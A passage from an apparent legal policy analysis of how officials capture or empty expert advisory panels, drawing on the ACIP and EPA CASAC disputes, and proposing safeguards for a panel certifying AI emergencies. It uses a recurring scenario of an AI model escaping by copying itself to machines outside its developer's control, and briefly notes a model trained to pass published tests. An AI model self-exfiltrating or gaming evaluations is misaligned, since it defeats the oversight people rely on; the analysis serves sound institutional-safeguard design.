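| 7 | 7 | 4th | 6 | 3rd | 6th |
| 8 | 8 | 4th | 5 | 3rd | 5th |
| 9 | 9 | 5th | 4 | 2nd | 4th |
| 10 | 10 | 5th | 3 | 2nd | 3rd |

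Raising the requirement from eight votes to nine delays a manufactured finding until the fifth round, which falls in the next presidential term. But it also lets the secretary block a genuine finding a year sooner, in the second round. The right number depends on which danger the drafter fears more. In this example, going from seven votes to eight doesn't change the timing, because each round replaces two members.

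Splitting the appointments makes it harder for the secretary to manufacture a finding or block one. If the secretary fills one of the two seats each year and someone independent fills the other, the secretary's appointees never hold more than six of the twelve seats, because the first is due to leave by the time a seventh is appointed. Six votes can't manufacture a finding even under simple majority rule, though they can still block one. If certification needs eight votes, five are enough to block it, and the secretary won't have five appointees until the fifth round. This works only if the other appointer really is independent and fills seats on time.

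#### Where the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that the existing members all agree. If certification needs eight votes and the members would have split 8–4 in favor, the secretary could block it in the first round by replacing only one supporter.

Resignations also shorten these times. If one member with years left to serve resigned before each round, the secretary would gain three seats a year, enough to block an eight-vote finding in the second round instead of the third and to have a majority in the third instead of the fourth. If five members resigned together in protest before the first round, their seats and the two already due to open would immediately give the secretary seven seats, which is a majority. Members who think a secretary is corrupting the panel can therefore do more good by staying. A drafter can limit the damage from resignations by having someone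 other than the usual appointer fill seats that open early.

Staggered terms also can't protect a new panel at the start, because it has no independent members yet. If one official chooses all twelve of the first members, the panel could be captured from its first day. Dividing the power to appoint is therefore especially important for the first set of appointments.

Finally, staggered terms can prolong a panel's capture. A secretary who served four years would leave behind eight loyal members, whose terms would not begin to expire until the seventh round. The next secretary's first two rounds would replace only the last four original members. If the loyal members kept voting the same way, they could block an eight-vote finding until the eighth round, near the end of the next presidential term.

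This is a good argument against making dismissal too hard, and it partly supports Regan's decision to clear out the EPA's boards in 2021. For-cause protection preserves whichever panel was appointed first, and a reformer may inherit a bad one. Split appointments seem the better protection here because they make capture less likely.

### Members who stay on and a freeze on membership

A holdover rule lets members serve until their successors are seated. The European panel has no such rule, so an official who delays appointments could leave it empty. Under a holdover rule, the official gains nothing by waiting, because the old members continue to vote. The rule doesn't protect members from dismissal, however. Millett and Walker agreed on this in Severino's case, where the law had a similar provision.

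A holdover rule also creates a new weakness, because the official can replace a member whose term has expired at any time. In the twelve-member example, a secretary who appointed nobody for three years would have six members serving on expired terms. If an AI company then reported an escaped model, the secretary could replace all six before the panel voted, which would be enough to block a finding under any threshold in the table.

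Congress could prevent this by freezing the panel's membership as soon as a developer or outside verifier files a report of a possible emergency, with an automatic timestamp that officials can't alter. If the freeze began only when the secretary referred the question to the panel, the secretary could replace members first.

People could abuse an early trigger too, by filing a weak report to keep a friendly panel in place. The freeze should expire, perhaps after 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. It should also cover only the reported question, so ordinary appointments can continue for everything else.

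The wording could affect whether the rule is constitutional. A rule that nobody may dismiss a member during the freeze is a limit on removal, and if the members are officers, it might not survive *Slaughter*. Congress could instead bar new members from voting on any question that was pending when they joined, which would leave the president free to dismiss members. That looks more like a voting procedure, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. But nobody appears to have tested this kind of rule, and a court could still decide that it limits removal in effect.

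If the law requires a fixed number of votes, the voting rule would be enough to stop an official from appointing new members mid-case to manufacture a finding. It wouldn't stop an official from suppressing a finding, because the official could fire its supporters and leave the remaining members short of the threshold. The best protection against that may be to make the panel vote quickly. If it had to hold a recorded preliminary vote within 48 hours of a report, the official would have to either fire members before knowing who supported the finding or fire them after their positions were public.

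### One vote to warn and another to act

A drafter can set different voting thresholds for different panel decisions. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown, so a warning can reasonably require fewer votes. The EU's panel already does something like this, with a lower threshold for seeking documents than for sending an alert.

Suppose the twelve-member panel in the example needs four votes for a public alert and eight for coercive action, such as a shutdown. To block an alert, a hostile secretary would need nine loyal members, which would take until the fifth round of appointments. After four years, four of the original members would remain, just enough to issue an alert if they all agreed. If an alert needed five votes, a secretary who served a full presidential term could block alerts. Requiring only three votes would be safer than four, because one of the four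 remaining members might resign or honestly disagree.

The low threshold would make false alerts easier. A secretary could have four loyal members by the second round, and a small group of sincere but overly worried experts could raise a false alert on their own. An alert should therefore have only modest effects, such as requiring the government to preserve evidence and reply in public. Even then, people would learn to ignore the panel if it raised too many false alerts.

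The vote to issue an alert and the vote to authorize a shutdown may also need to come from different bodies. Only some of the Preventive Services Task Force's grades, the A and B grades, have legal force, but that was enough to make its members officers. If the people who issue alerts could also authorize shutdowns, they could lose the protection they would have if they only issued alerts. Congress could instead have a protected panel issue alerts and report to Congress, and leave coercive action to a court or to a second panel that the president can control.

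Extra votes and extra bodies take time. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules can keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. In the case of the escaped model, the government could use a 45-day provisional order to stop the machines on the day of the alert, and would need the second vote only to keep them off.

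## What courts can repair after a panel is restaffed

If an official restaffs a panel despite such rules, people who object can sue. In the lawsuit over ACIP, a judge suspended the panel's new members and the votes they had cast. But the 17 dismissed members did not get their seats back, and the committee has not been able to vote since. The order also came 280 days after the dismissals, while in the case of the escaped model, the government might need a finding within days.

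### What a challenger must show

FACA sets rules for advisory committees but doesn't clearly give anyone the right to sue when those rules are broken. Challengers therefore rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside agency action that is unlawful or unreasonable. They must have standing, meaning the action causes them a concrete injury that a court can remedy. They must also challenge a final agency action, which completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The judge also needs a legal standard to apply, because the APA exempts decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion.

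Murphy readily found that the plaintiffs had standing. He reasoned that FACA requires balance partly so that people directly affected by a committee's work have some representation on it, so ignoring the requirement injures them. The plaintiffs were medical organizations and individual patients, and vaccine advice plainly affects both. The government disagrees. Woodward and Zorn argued that an interest in who sits on a committee is not a concrete injury. They attributed the doctors' costs to the CDC director's decision to adopt a recommendation and to the choices of insurers and patients.

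Standing to sue would be much easier to show if the panel certified a false emergency than if it refused to certify a real one. A company forced to shut down its best model would lose money immediately. An uncertified emergency would endanger the public as a whole, and judges are often reluctant to hear suits over a risk that everyone shares. A cloud company with an escaped model on its machines might have standing, but only if it knew the model was there.

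The requirement that an action be final causes different problems. Murphy treated the January 2026 cut to the childhood schedule as final because the schedule affects what insurers must cover and when doctors are liable. He was less sure about Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines. It may not have been final, because the CDC still had to carry it out, or the CDC's later changes may have replaced it. Murphy didn't decide which, and the order survived because the plaintiffs had not shown that they could challenge it in either case.

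The government argues that courts can't review the appointments. According to Woodward and Zorn, naming a member is not a rule, an order or any other action covered by the Administrative Procedure Act, and ACIP's recommendations aren't binding until the CDC director adopts them. If the appeals judges agree, opponents of a restaffed AI panel might have to wait until officials act on its finding before suing.

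If a restaffed panel suppresses a finding, there might never be an action to challenge in court. Judges can order an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific step. They could enforce a statute that requires the panel to vote within 48 hours of a report, but not one that merely allows it to vote.

An argument that helps challengers under one law can hurt them under the other. Murphy asked both sides whether the Supreme Court's *Braidwood* decision meant that FACA no longer covered ACIP. The plaintiffs said it did not, because ACIP is mainly advisory and its recommendations trigger insurance coverage only when the director adopts them. The government now treats that answer as a concession that only the director's decision has legal effect. If an AI panel's findings were binding, they would be easier to challenge, but FACA's balance rule might not apply to the panel. Congress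 could avoid this problem by writing a balance requirement and a right to sue into the panel's own statute, although challengers would still need a concrete injury.

### Can a judge tell whether a panel is balanced?

FACA requires fair balance without defining it, and judges have disagreed for decades about whether they can enforce the requirement. In a 1989 case, consumer groups complained that a food safety committee was unbalanced. Of the three appeals judges in Washington who heard the case, one thought the question was not for courts, one thought the committee was balanced enough, and one thought it was unbalanced.

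In *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health v. Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2008), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the federal requirement that advisory committees be fairly balanced in viewpoint. Public health advocates wanted a representative on the committees through which industries advise the government on trade. The court concluded that the law gave it no meaningful standard for deciding which viewpoints such a committee needed.

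In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), one of the suits over Pruitt's ban on EPA grant holders, the appeals court in Boston reached the opposite conclusion. It accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many ways, but held that courts can still review whether the balance is fair, given the committee's functions. The decision binds trial judges in Massachusetts, where the pediatricians sued Kennedy.

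Later in 2020, a trial judge in Washington reached a similar conclusion in *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr*, a case about a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The judge reasoned that Congress had passed FACA to limit officials' discretion, which suggested that it didn't intend to rule out court review.

These decisions are less contradictory than they look, because a committee on trade could need almost any viewpoint, whereas a commission on policing fairly obviously needs someone from outside law enforcement. An AI panel that answers one narrow question would be closer to the policing commission. A judge could probably tell whether its members knew how to test a model, but would find it much harder to decide whether too many of them thought AI emergencies were overblown, and a careful official would create that kind of imbalance.

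The government applies the argument about discretion even to extreme policies. When Murphy asked at a hearing on the vaccine schedule whether courts could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said they could not.

### What Murphy decided about ACIP

Murphy compared the members' experience with the committee's job of advising on the use of vaccines. "Even under the most generous reading," he wrote, only six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He found no evidence of relevant experience for another six, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician. The remaining three had some experience, but not enough to count as expertise. One of them, a professor of operations management, had only two papers on vaccines in the court record, both from 2025.

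The count of six included the two members appointed in February, after the plaintiffs had filed their motion. Murphy assumed these two were qualified without checking. Of the 13 people whose qualifications he did check, only four passed.

He took his standards mostly from the government's own documents. ACIP's charter, which Kennedy had signed, called for people with knowledge of immunization and expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. A membership balance plan from January 2024 gave more detail, listing specialties to balance and describing how officials should look for candidates.

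Kennedy's haste also counted against him. Choosing members had historically taken about two years and involved letters of recommendation and an in-depth review by a steering committee. Kennedy named the first replacements less than four months after taking office. The department did not publish a call for nominations and ignored its own year-round application process. The government said these procedures weren't binding, but Murphy considered the failure to follow them strong evidence that the new committee violated FACA.

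This approach would more easily stop an official who restaffs a panel carelessly than one who does it skillfully. The government's lawyers offered little more than the CDC website's summary of each member's credentials, and Murphy acknowledged that better evidence might change his view of individual members. He also did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence over the committee, because the balance claim was enough. So the case doesn't settle whether a court would suspend well-qualified experts whom an official had chosen for their opinions, and choosing such experts is the more likely way to capture an AI panel.

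#### A remedy that left no working panel

The plaintiffs wanted Murphy to ban the new committee from meeting. The government said that if he found an imbalance, he should suspend only enough members to correct it. Murphy thought this would amount to choosing the committee himself. He stayed, or temporarily suspended, all 13 appointments, including those of the four members who had passed review, because the selection process had tainted the whole committee. He also stayed every vote the new committee had taken.

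Murphy's order suspended the new appointments but did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so it emptied seats without filling them. He wrote that the committee could not meet without nearly all its members.

That was a reasonable way for a judge to avoid running a health department, but it helps only challengers who want to undo something the panel has done. If an official had restaffed an AI panel to prevent a finding, suspending the new members would also prevent it. And an honest successor to that official could not fill the seats quickly if judges expected a selection process that used to take two years.

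The judge in the policing case eventually avoided this problem by letting the commission publish its report with a notice that the commission had violated FACA. A similar notice on an AI panel's finding would at least warn readers, though it wouldn't stop officials from acting on the finding.

### The appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. Woodward and Zorn called Murphy's review of each member "judicial credentialing" and warned that other courts could copy it for committees across the government. They also said the legal standard for fair balance is unsettled. They think a judge should set aside a final agency action, if there is one, and let the agency restore the balance itself.

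They argued that *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* did not help the plaintiffs, because the scientists in that case had challenged a written policy that barred a whole class of people. Kennedy had made a series of appointments over seven months without issuing such a policy. If the appeals judges accept this distinction, an official could lower the legal risk by never writing down the rule behind the appointments.

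At the October 6 hearing, some of the judges were troubled by Murphy's order. Raymond reported that Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorized or justified blocking the appointees, and that it was hard to know what harm the remedy was meant to address. One judge could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

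The text of Murphy's order gives some support to these doubts. He cited the APA's provision on stays when he suspended the January schedule, but not when he suspended the appointments and votes. He also examined whether the schedule and the May 2025 order were final agency actions, but not whether the appointments were.

The appeal still appears to be undecided, and questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result. If the government wins, the old votes will remain suspended, but the 13 members could return and take the same votes again.

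### Two earlier victories with limited effect

Opponents of Pruitt's EPA grant rule also won in court, but more than two years after he announced it. In February 2020, a federal judge in New York found that the agency had not justified the rule, and the court later struck it down. By then Pruitt and Wheeler had replaced all of CASAC's members, and the new members kept their seats. The agency followed their advice on soot in December 2020.

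The suit over Wright's Climate Working Group moved faster. Environmental groups sued in August 2025, and the Energy Department disbanded the working group within weeks. In January 2026 the judge declared that the department had violated FACA, but the EPA still rescinded the endangerment finding the next month. The suit's more useful result may have been the release of emails showing how officials had directed the working group's work.

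In both cases the challengers were right about the law, and officials had already used the experts they wanted.

### Where the 280 days went

| Step in the ACIP case | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy dismisses the 17 members | June 9, 2025 | |
| Plaintiffs first challenge the restaffing in a complaint | November 5, 2025 | 149 |
| Plaintiffs ask for temporary relief | January 26, 2026 | 82 |
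| Murphy suspends the appointments and votes | March 16, 2026 | 49 |
| Appeals judges hear the case | October 6, 2026 | 204 |

The plaintiffs took 149 of the 280 days to challenge the restaffing, although they had already sued over the COVID-19 order in July. They took another 82 days to ask for temporary relief. During that time Murphy was also considering the government's request to dismiss the case, which he denied on January 6. He said he had consistently offered to speed things up. Still, the last stage, after the plaintiffs asked for relief, took 49 days, four more than a provisional order can last under the FRONTIER Act.

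Courts can move much faster. Judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, and Murphy's came, probably deliberately, two days before the committee was due to meet. A challenger to an AI panel might also find it easier to prove urgency. Murphy called it a "close call" whether the ACIP plaintiffs faced irreparable harm, but a mistaken vote on an escaped model could be impossible to correct later.

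However, Murphy held two hearings and read dozens of sworn statements before he ruled. A judge in an AI case might also have to review secret evidence, yet the panel could vote and the government could act within two days. A court probably could not assess the balance of a whole panel in that time.

Appeals add uncertainty. Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reported the government's appeal on May 11, eight weeks after the order. A month later, the government asked for a faster schedule, with a hearing in August. The medical groups opposed the request and said the health department had been stalling for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The committee has now been under the order for almost as long as it took to obtain the order.

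A court can suspend a panel's votes, but the president can still give the same advice without the panel. The administration promoted its policy this way in August, when the president issued an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, as Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported.

### Rules that a judge can apply quickly

The challengers to the new ACIP won their first round largely because the government had written down what a balanced committee should look like. Agencies no longer have to do this in as much detail. Until December 16, 2025, they needed a membership balance plan whenever they established or renewed an advisory committee. The General Services Administration then dropped that requirement from the regulations, along with an instruction to use a variety of methods to reach groups likely to hold the missing points of view. ACIP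 still had a plan when Murphy ruled, but the regulations wouldn't require one for a new AI committee.

Agencies can rewrite charters too. After Murphy relied on ACIP's charter in ruling against the government, the department adopted a new one. *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope* (Pkhakadze, 2026) describes the change as expanding membership. The psychiatrist and the transplant surgeon would probably fit the new charter's looser wording more easily, though FACA's balance requirement would still apply. The government was therefore able to change one of the standards for the next set of appointments after losing in court.

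Qualifications set by Congress are harder to undo than an agency's own, because an agency can't rewrite a statute. Congress could also say who may sue and give the court a deadline of a few days. But a deadline would help only if the judge had a simple question to answer. To decide whether ACIP was fairly balanced, Murphy had to examine the careers of 13 people and consider what counts as expertise. He could have checked much faster whether the secretary had published each candidate's name 30 days before the appointment.

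The rule barring new members from voting on pending questions would be just as quick to enforce, because a challenger would need only the dates of the report and the appointment.

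## Keeping a credible finding available if the panel is captured or empty

A judge can stop a restaffed panel's vote from counting, but can't supply the finding the old members would have made. If the rules on appointment and dismissal fail, the public, Congress and other governments will need another way to learn what independent experts think. In 2019, for example, air pollution scientists whom the EPA had dismissed met on their own and published their advice. Since 2025, medical groups and states have issued vaccine recommendations that compete with the CDC's.

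### The soot experts who met after their dismissal

On October 10, 2019, exactly a year after Wheeler abolished CASAC's panel on particle pollution, 20 of its experts began a two-day meeting as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted the meeting, and H. Christopher Frey chaired it. The members donated their time.

The dismissed experts had an advantage that AI experts might not have, because the EPA's career staff had published a draft assessment of the evidence and they could work from the same document as CASAC. According to *The Experts Have Spoken* (Goldman, 2019), they agreed with the staff that the existing limits did not protect public health. They recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. Both ranges were tighter than the staff's.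 They called the arguments for keeping the existing limits "specious."

The experts sent their letter to Wheeler and CASAC that month, but it had little more official standing than any other public comment. They also couldn't question the EPA's scientists, who in a normal review would have answered their comments and revised the assessment. In December 2020 the agency kept the annual limit at 12.

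The dismissed experts' advice looks better in hindsight. CASAC's members under Regan unanimously found the limit of 12 inadequate, and a majority favored 8 to 10, the range the dismissed experts had recommended. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that a minority preferred 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9 in 2024, and an appeals court upheld that limit, refusing a request from Trump's EPA to throw it out (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

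Anyone wondering in 2019 whether to trust CASAC's advice could have learned from the letter that many specialists disagreed with it. The EPA took more than four years to adopt a limit in the range those specialists recommended. The 2019 meeting may not have changed policy, because Regan's committee might have reached the same range anyway.

### Rival vaccine recommendations

The response to Kennedy's changes was much larger. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), which was already suing him, published COVID-19 vaccine recommendations that differed from the CDC's. CIDRAP reported that the AAP released a full schedule covering 18 diseases on January 26, 2026, three weeks after the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines. According to YubaNet, more than 12 national medical societies, representing over a million clinicians, endorsed it.

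CIDRAP's Vaccine Integrity Project took on some of the evidence review that ACIP used to do. At its first public meeting, the project found no new evidence to support the health department's changes to COVID-19 advice for pregnant women and high-risk children, according to AONL's *Vaccine Integrity Project says HHS vaccine changes flawed*. IDSA Reporter noted that the project also publishes its search protocols so others can check how it reached its conclusions.

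#### How many states followed

By September 2025, 22 states had stopped following CDC recommendations for at least some childhood vaccines. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted 28 by January 20, 2026, including Washington, D.C. The number that had stopped following them for all childhood vaccines rose from 9 to 25. By March, the overall count had reached 30, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*.

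Most of these states follow the AAP. Fourteen also belong to one of two regional alliances, and the West Coast alliance issued its own recommendations on COVID-19, flu and RSV for the 2025–26 season, according to KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access*.

The states split mostly by party. By January, every state with a Democratic governor had left except Virginia, whose governor had just taken office. Only four states with Republican governors had left, and two of those did so over hepatitis B alone. Independent advice therefore reached a majority of states, but mainly those whose leaders already distrusted Kennedy.

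#### Which laws changed

A state can announce that it follows the AAP without changing what its laws require. Laws and regulations in 49 states refer to ACIP, according to ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law*, and legislatures had to rewrite these one at a time. In the year to July 31, 2026, 11 states and Washington, D.C., passed laws that loosened their ties to ACIP, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026).

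| What the new laws rely on | Where |
|---|---|
| State health officials | Maryland (in addition to ACIP), Rhode Island, Washington |
| State health officials or medical societies | Colorado, New Mexico, New York, Vermont |
| Earlier recommendations or rules, which state officials can add to or update | California, Connecticut, Oregon |
| State guidelines developed by an expert committee | Illinois |
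| The health director, together with an outside medical or public health organization | Washington, D.C. |

Most of these laws give a large role to a state health official, who could also be a political appointee. The laws are still safer than relying on ACIP, mainly because nobody can replace the health officials of a dozen jurisdictions at once.

Insurance rules have changed more slowly. As of April 16, 2026, 38 states and Washington, D.C., still used ACIP's current recommendations to decide which vaccines private insurers must cover, according to KFF's *State Requirements for Private Insurance Coverage of Vaccines* (2026). New York and Rhode Island were among them, but by the end of July both had passed laws to change this.

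Insurers have been more flexible than the law. AHIP's pledge to keep covering vaccines through 2027 applies to insurers with more than 200 million customers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Blue Cross and Blue Shield Companies Statement on Vaccines* (2026) makes a similar promise for companies that cover one in three Americans, but it refers to vaccines that ACIP recommends and doesn't mention the AAP.

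Self-interest may explain some of this. Recamara's *US insurers back vaccines through 2027 as Trump signs EO* quotes the epidemiologist Elizabeth Jacobs, who said insurers know that treating children hospitalized with measles costs far more than vaccinating them. A cloud company would often have the opposite incentive, because it would lose money by shutting down a customer's machines on the advice of unofficial experts.

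### Why this would be harder for an AI emergency

The soot experts and the AAP could both work from published studies. With the escaped model, the developer would hold the test results, the cloud company would hold the activity logs, and the government might classify both. Dismissed members who had seen the evidence would still have to keep it secret. A group that hadn't seen it could do little more than ask the government to investigate, because outside experts can't force a company to hand over data.

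Time is another problem. The soot experts met a year after their dismissal. The AAP took about 12 weeks to answer Kennedy's COVID-19 order. It answered the January schedule in three weeks, but it was largely defending vaccines that doctors already recommended.

States and insurers could also fall back on ACIP's old recommendations, but these don't cover anything new. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) gives the example of a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults and that the Food and Drug Administration approved during the halt. Almost any AI emergency would also be new, so a panel's old findings wouldn't cover it.

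#### Liability

People who act on unofficial advice may worry about lawsuits. In August 2025, Kennedy wrote that recommendations departing from the CDC's list were "not shielded from liability under the 1986 Vaccine Injury Act," according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Dorit Reiss, a law professor quoted by the partisan blog Crooks and Liars (2025), called this misleading because the law's protections don't depend on what the AAP recommends. McKay (2025) was also skeptical of the threat in *Amid Vaccine Tumult, RFK Jr.'s Liability Threat A 'Red Herring'*.

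Reiss is probably right, but a weak threat can still make a cautious hospital hesitate. Vermont's new law addresses this by giving immunity to providers who follow the state health commissioner's standing orders. A cloud company that cut off a customer because of an unofficial AI warning could face a claim for breach of contract, so Congress could give such companies similar immunity.

#### Conflicting advice

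Kates and Bell warned that conflicting recommendations are hard for parents and doctors to navigate and could further reduce vaccination. There is less direct evidence of how much confusion the rival schedules caused. CIDRAP cited polls in which most Americans misunderstood "shared clinical decision-making," but that is the federal government's term. The AAP's president blamed the federal changes for the confusion.

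Disagreement could do more harm in an AI emergency. If 30 states follow the AAP, children in those states still benefit. But if three of four cloud companies shut down an escaped model and the fourth doesn't because it trusts the restaffed panel, the model can keep running.

### What Congress could set up in advance

Both experiments relied on volunteers who organized after the damage was done. Congress could instead act before anyone is dismissed, by giving independent experts the evidence and requiring them to use it.

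#### A reserve panel with its own access to evidence

A reserve panel would take up a pending question if dismissals or vacancies stopped the main panel from voting. Developers would have to send each emergency report to both panels at the same time, because if reserve members relied on the secretary to forward the evidence, the secretary could withhold it.

The reserve's members would be easier to protect from dismissal if the Comptroller General chose them and they reported to Congress. But their finding could then only show that qualified people saw an emergency, not authorize a shutdown.

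The reserve's biggest drawback is that more people would know how the model escaped. The executive branch also controls security clearances, so it could revoke the members' access without dismissing them. Direct reports from companies would help only with evidence the government hadn't classified. The reserve would also need regular practice, or its members would spend the first day of an emergency learning the procedures. ACIP's small budget suggests that money shouldn't be an obstacle.

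#### A second panel with a different appointer

A second panel would work alongside the first at all times. Its value depends on whether either panel can act alone or both must agree.

Suppose an official who wants to suppress a finding has an independent 20 percent chance of controlling each of two panels. If either panel can issue an alert, the official must control both to block it, which has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2). If both must approve a shutdown, controlling one is enough to block it, and the chance rises to 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). An official with the same odds who wants to manufacture a finding would have a 36 percent chance of being able to force a false alert and a 4 percent chance of being able to force a false shutdown.

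This supports letting either panel warn but requiring both to approve a shutdown, if the drafter worries more about false shutdowns than missed ones. The panels wouldn't really be independent, however, because a president who captured one would probably try to capture the other. Two approvals also take longer than one, and each panel could blame the other for a mistake.

#### Foreign panels

The US government can't dismiss the members of the EU's scientific panel. The European Commission lists two Americans among them, along with experts in testing AI models and in cybersecurity. A warning from such a group could help other governments decide what to do and might persuade Americans who distrusted their own panel.

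The European panel's finding would probably come too late for the first few days, because the panel must first vote and regulators then have two weeks to respond. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, and American secrecy laws might stop a US company from sharing evidence with them. Americans also couldn't vote out the people who chose the panel, and a secretary could plausibly object that Europeans have an interest in seeing America's strongest AI company shut down.

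#### Published criteria and test results

Congress could require the panel to publish in advance what it would count as an emergency. One criterion might be that a model has copied itself to machines its developer doesn't control and is still running there. If test results were also public, outside researchers could compare them with the criteria, much as the soot experts could review the EPA's draft.

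Publishing test results is fast and makes a biased finding easier to challenge. But detailed results could help criminals or reveal trade secrets, and a developer could train its model to pass the published tests without making it safer. A summary would carry less risk but would be harder to check.

#### Signed dissents and draft findings

Members who disagree with a finding could publish signed reasons, as long as they left out secret evidence. This works best when an official has replaced only some of the panel. If all the original members are gone, nobody with an independent view remains to dissent, unless the law also lets dismissed members file a statement. Signing would make members more accountable but could expose them to retaliation.

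If the whole panel were dismissed, a duty to publish draft findings would work better. Members would file each draft with an office outside the secretary's department, such as the Government Accountability Office. If they were dismissed while a question was pending, that office would publish a redacted draft within 24 hours and send the full version to Congress, so the dismissals would draw attention to the finding the official wanted to prevent.

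A reasonable compromise might be to publish the panel's drafts when a third of its members leave within a week for any reason. If only dismissals counted, an official could pressure members to resign to avoid publication, but if a single resignation were enough, any member could force publication by quitting. Drafts can also be wrong, and the office would need security staff who could remove dangerous details overnight.

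#### Automatic triggers

A statute could also impose a short restriction without a vote when a measurable event occurs. For example, once an independent verifier confirmed that a copy of an AI model was running outside the developer's control, cloud companies might have to preserve the evidence and isolate the machines for seven days.

This is the fastest option, but someone must still confirm the event, and an official could try to control the verifier instead of the panel. No panel would weigh whether the restriction made sense in a particular case, and a harmless research test might trigger it. The criteria could also become outdated within months.

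Air pollution law shows how officials can delay even a numerical rule. Monitors can measure whether an area exceeds the soot limit, but the EPA must officially identify the areas that violate it. Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that a judge rejected the agency's arguments for moving slowly and ordered it to identify those areas by February 6, 2027. An AI trigger should therefore bind the cloud companies without an official having to announce that it applies.

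### If the members are dismissed the day before a vote

Suppose the nine-member panel is due to vote on the escaped model at noon on Wednesday. The developer reported the escape on Sunday, a verifier confirmed it on Monday, and six members have approved a draft finding that there is an emergency. At noon on Tuesday, the secretary, who opposes a shutdown, dismisses all nine.

Without any backup, the public might have only a few interviews by noon on Friday, 72 hours later, with former members who can't discuss the evidence. Each option would add something different, assuming that Congress had already set it up:

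| Option | What it could deliver by noon on Friday | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve panel | An advisory finding on Thursday, if it received the evidence on Sunday | The administration classifies the evidence or revokes members' clearances |
| Second panel | A public alert, if it was already studying the case | The same administration has captured it too |
| EU panel | Perhaps the start of a draft alert | Members lack evidence |
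| Published criteria and test results | An outside assessment within hours of publication | The results leave out important details for security reasons |
| Signed dissents | Signed statements, if the law allows them from dismissed members | Secrecy rules remove most of the reasons |
| Duty to publish drafts | A redacted draft on Wednesday and the full version in Congress | The secretary dismisses members before they write a draft |
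| Automatic trigger | Isolated machines from Monday until the following Monday | The model has already copied itself to a country where the law doesn't apply |

The most useful combination is probably the automatic trigger, the published draft and the reserve panel. The trigger would isolate the machines before the secretary dismissed anyone. The draft would show on Wednesday what the secretary had stopped, and the reserve panel's finding on Thursday would show whether a separate group agreed. The seven-day restriction would still have three days left on Friday.

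The secretary could still refuse to order a longer shutdown. But a cloud company could decide to keep the machines off, and immunity from lawsuits would make that easier if the reserve had found an emergency. Members of Congress could also use the full draft to question the secretary.

Suppose the model never escaped, and the secretary dismisses the nine members because six of them refuse to certify a false emergency. The automatic trigger wouldn't apply, because no verifier had found a copy. The draft and the reserve's finding would give Congress and the developer strong evidence against the secretary, but neither would stop new members from certifying an emergency on Friday. Requiring the second panel's approval could stop the shutdown if that panel was still independent. The developer would also have good reason to publish its own test results immediately, which it might not do if the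 model had really escaped.

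## Judging a replacement and the finding that follows it

An official who replaces a whole panel may be repairing it. The old members may have taken money from the companies they judge, or an earlier official may have picked them for their opinions. Outsiders must decide whether the replacement was justified, and how far to believe the new members when they announce an emergency or deny one. Outsiders can rarely be certain about either, but how the official carries out the replacement gives useful evidence about both.

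### The case for letting officials replace a panel

A certifying panel has to judge how much risk people should tolerate. Voters have as much right to an opinion on this as engineers do, and they can vote out a president but not a panel. When Kennedy dismissed ACIP's 17 members, he noted that 13 had joined in 2024 under President Biden, according to Avalere Health's *A Turning Point for US Vaccine Policy?* Their terms ran up to four years, so many could have stayed until 2028, the last full year of Trump's presidency.

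This argument is strongest when a panel's finding takes effect automatically, because otherwise no one voters can remove would be responsible for a shutdown. It is much weaker for an advisory panel. An official who disagrees with advisers can openly overrule them, as Walensky did with ACIP in 2021, whereas replacing them hides who made the decision.

Experts can also share blind spots, particularly if the same professional bodies nominate them year after year. Kennedy called ACIP "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine," according to the Washington Examiner's *Fired vaccine panel experts received thousands from Big Pharma*. ACIP's 2021 vote against boosters for some workers suggests he was exaggerating. Still, outsiders can't tell from a voting record whether a committee that approves nearly everything is right each time or has stopped checking carefully.

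The obvious remedy for groupthink is to add people who think differently, which doesn't require dismissing anyone. John Graham, who chaired the EPA's Science Advisory Board until Regan dismissed its members, wrote in The Washington Times (2021) that Regan should have appointed experts in the fields where the board was weakest, and enlarged it if necessary. Officials can abuse enlargement too, since a few extra seats can reverse a close vote.

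#### Kennedy's conflict-of-interest charge

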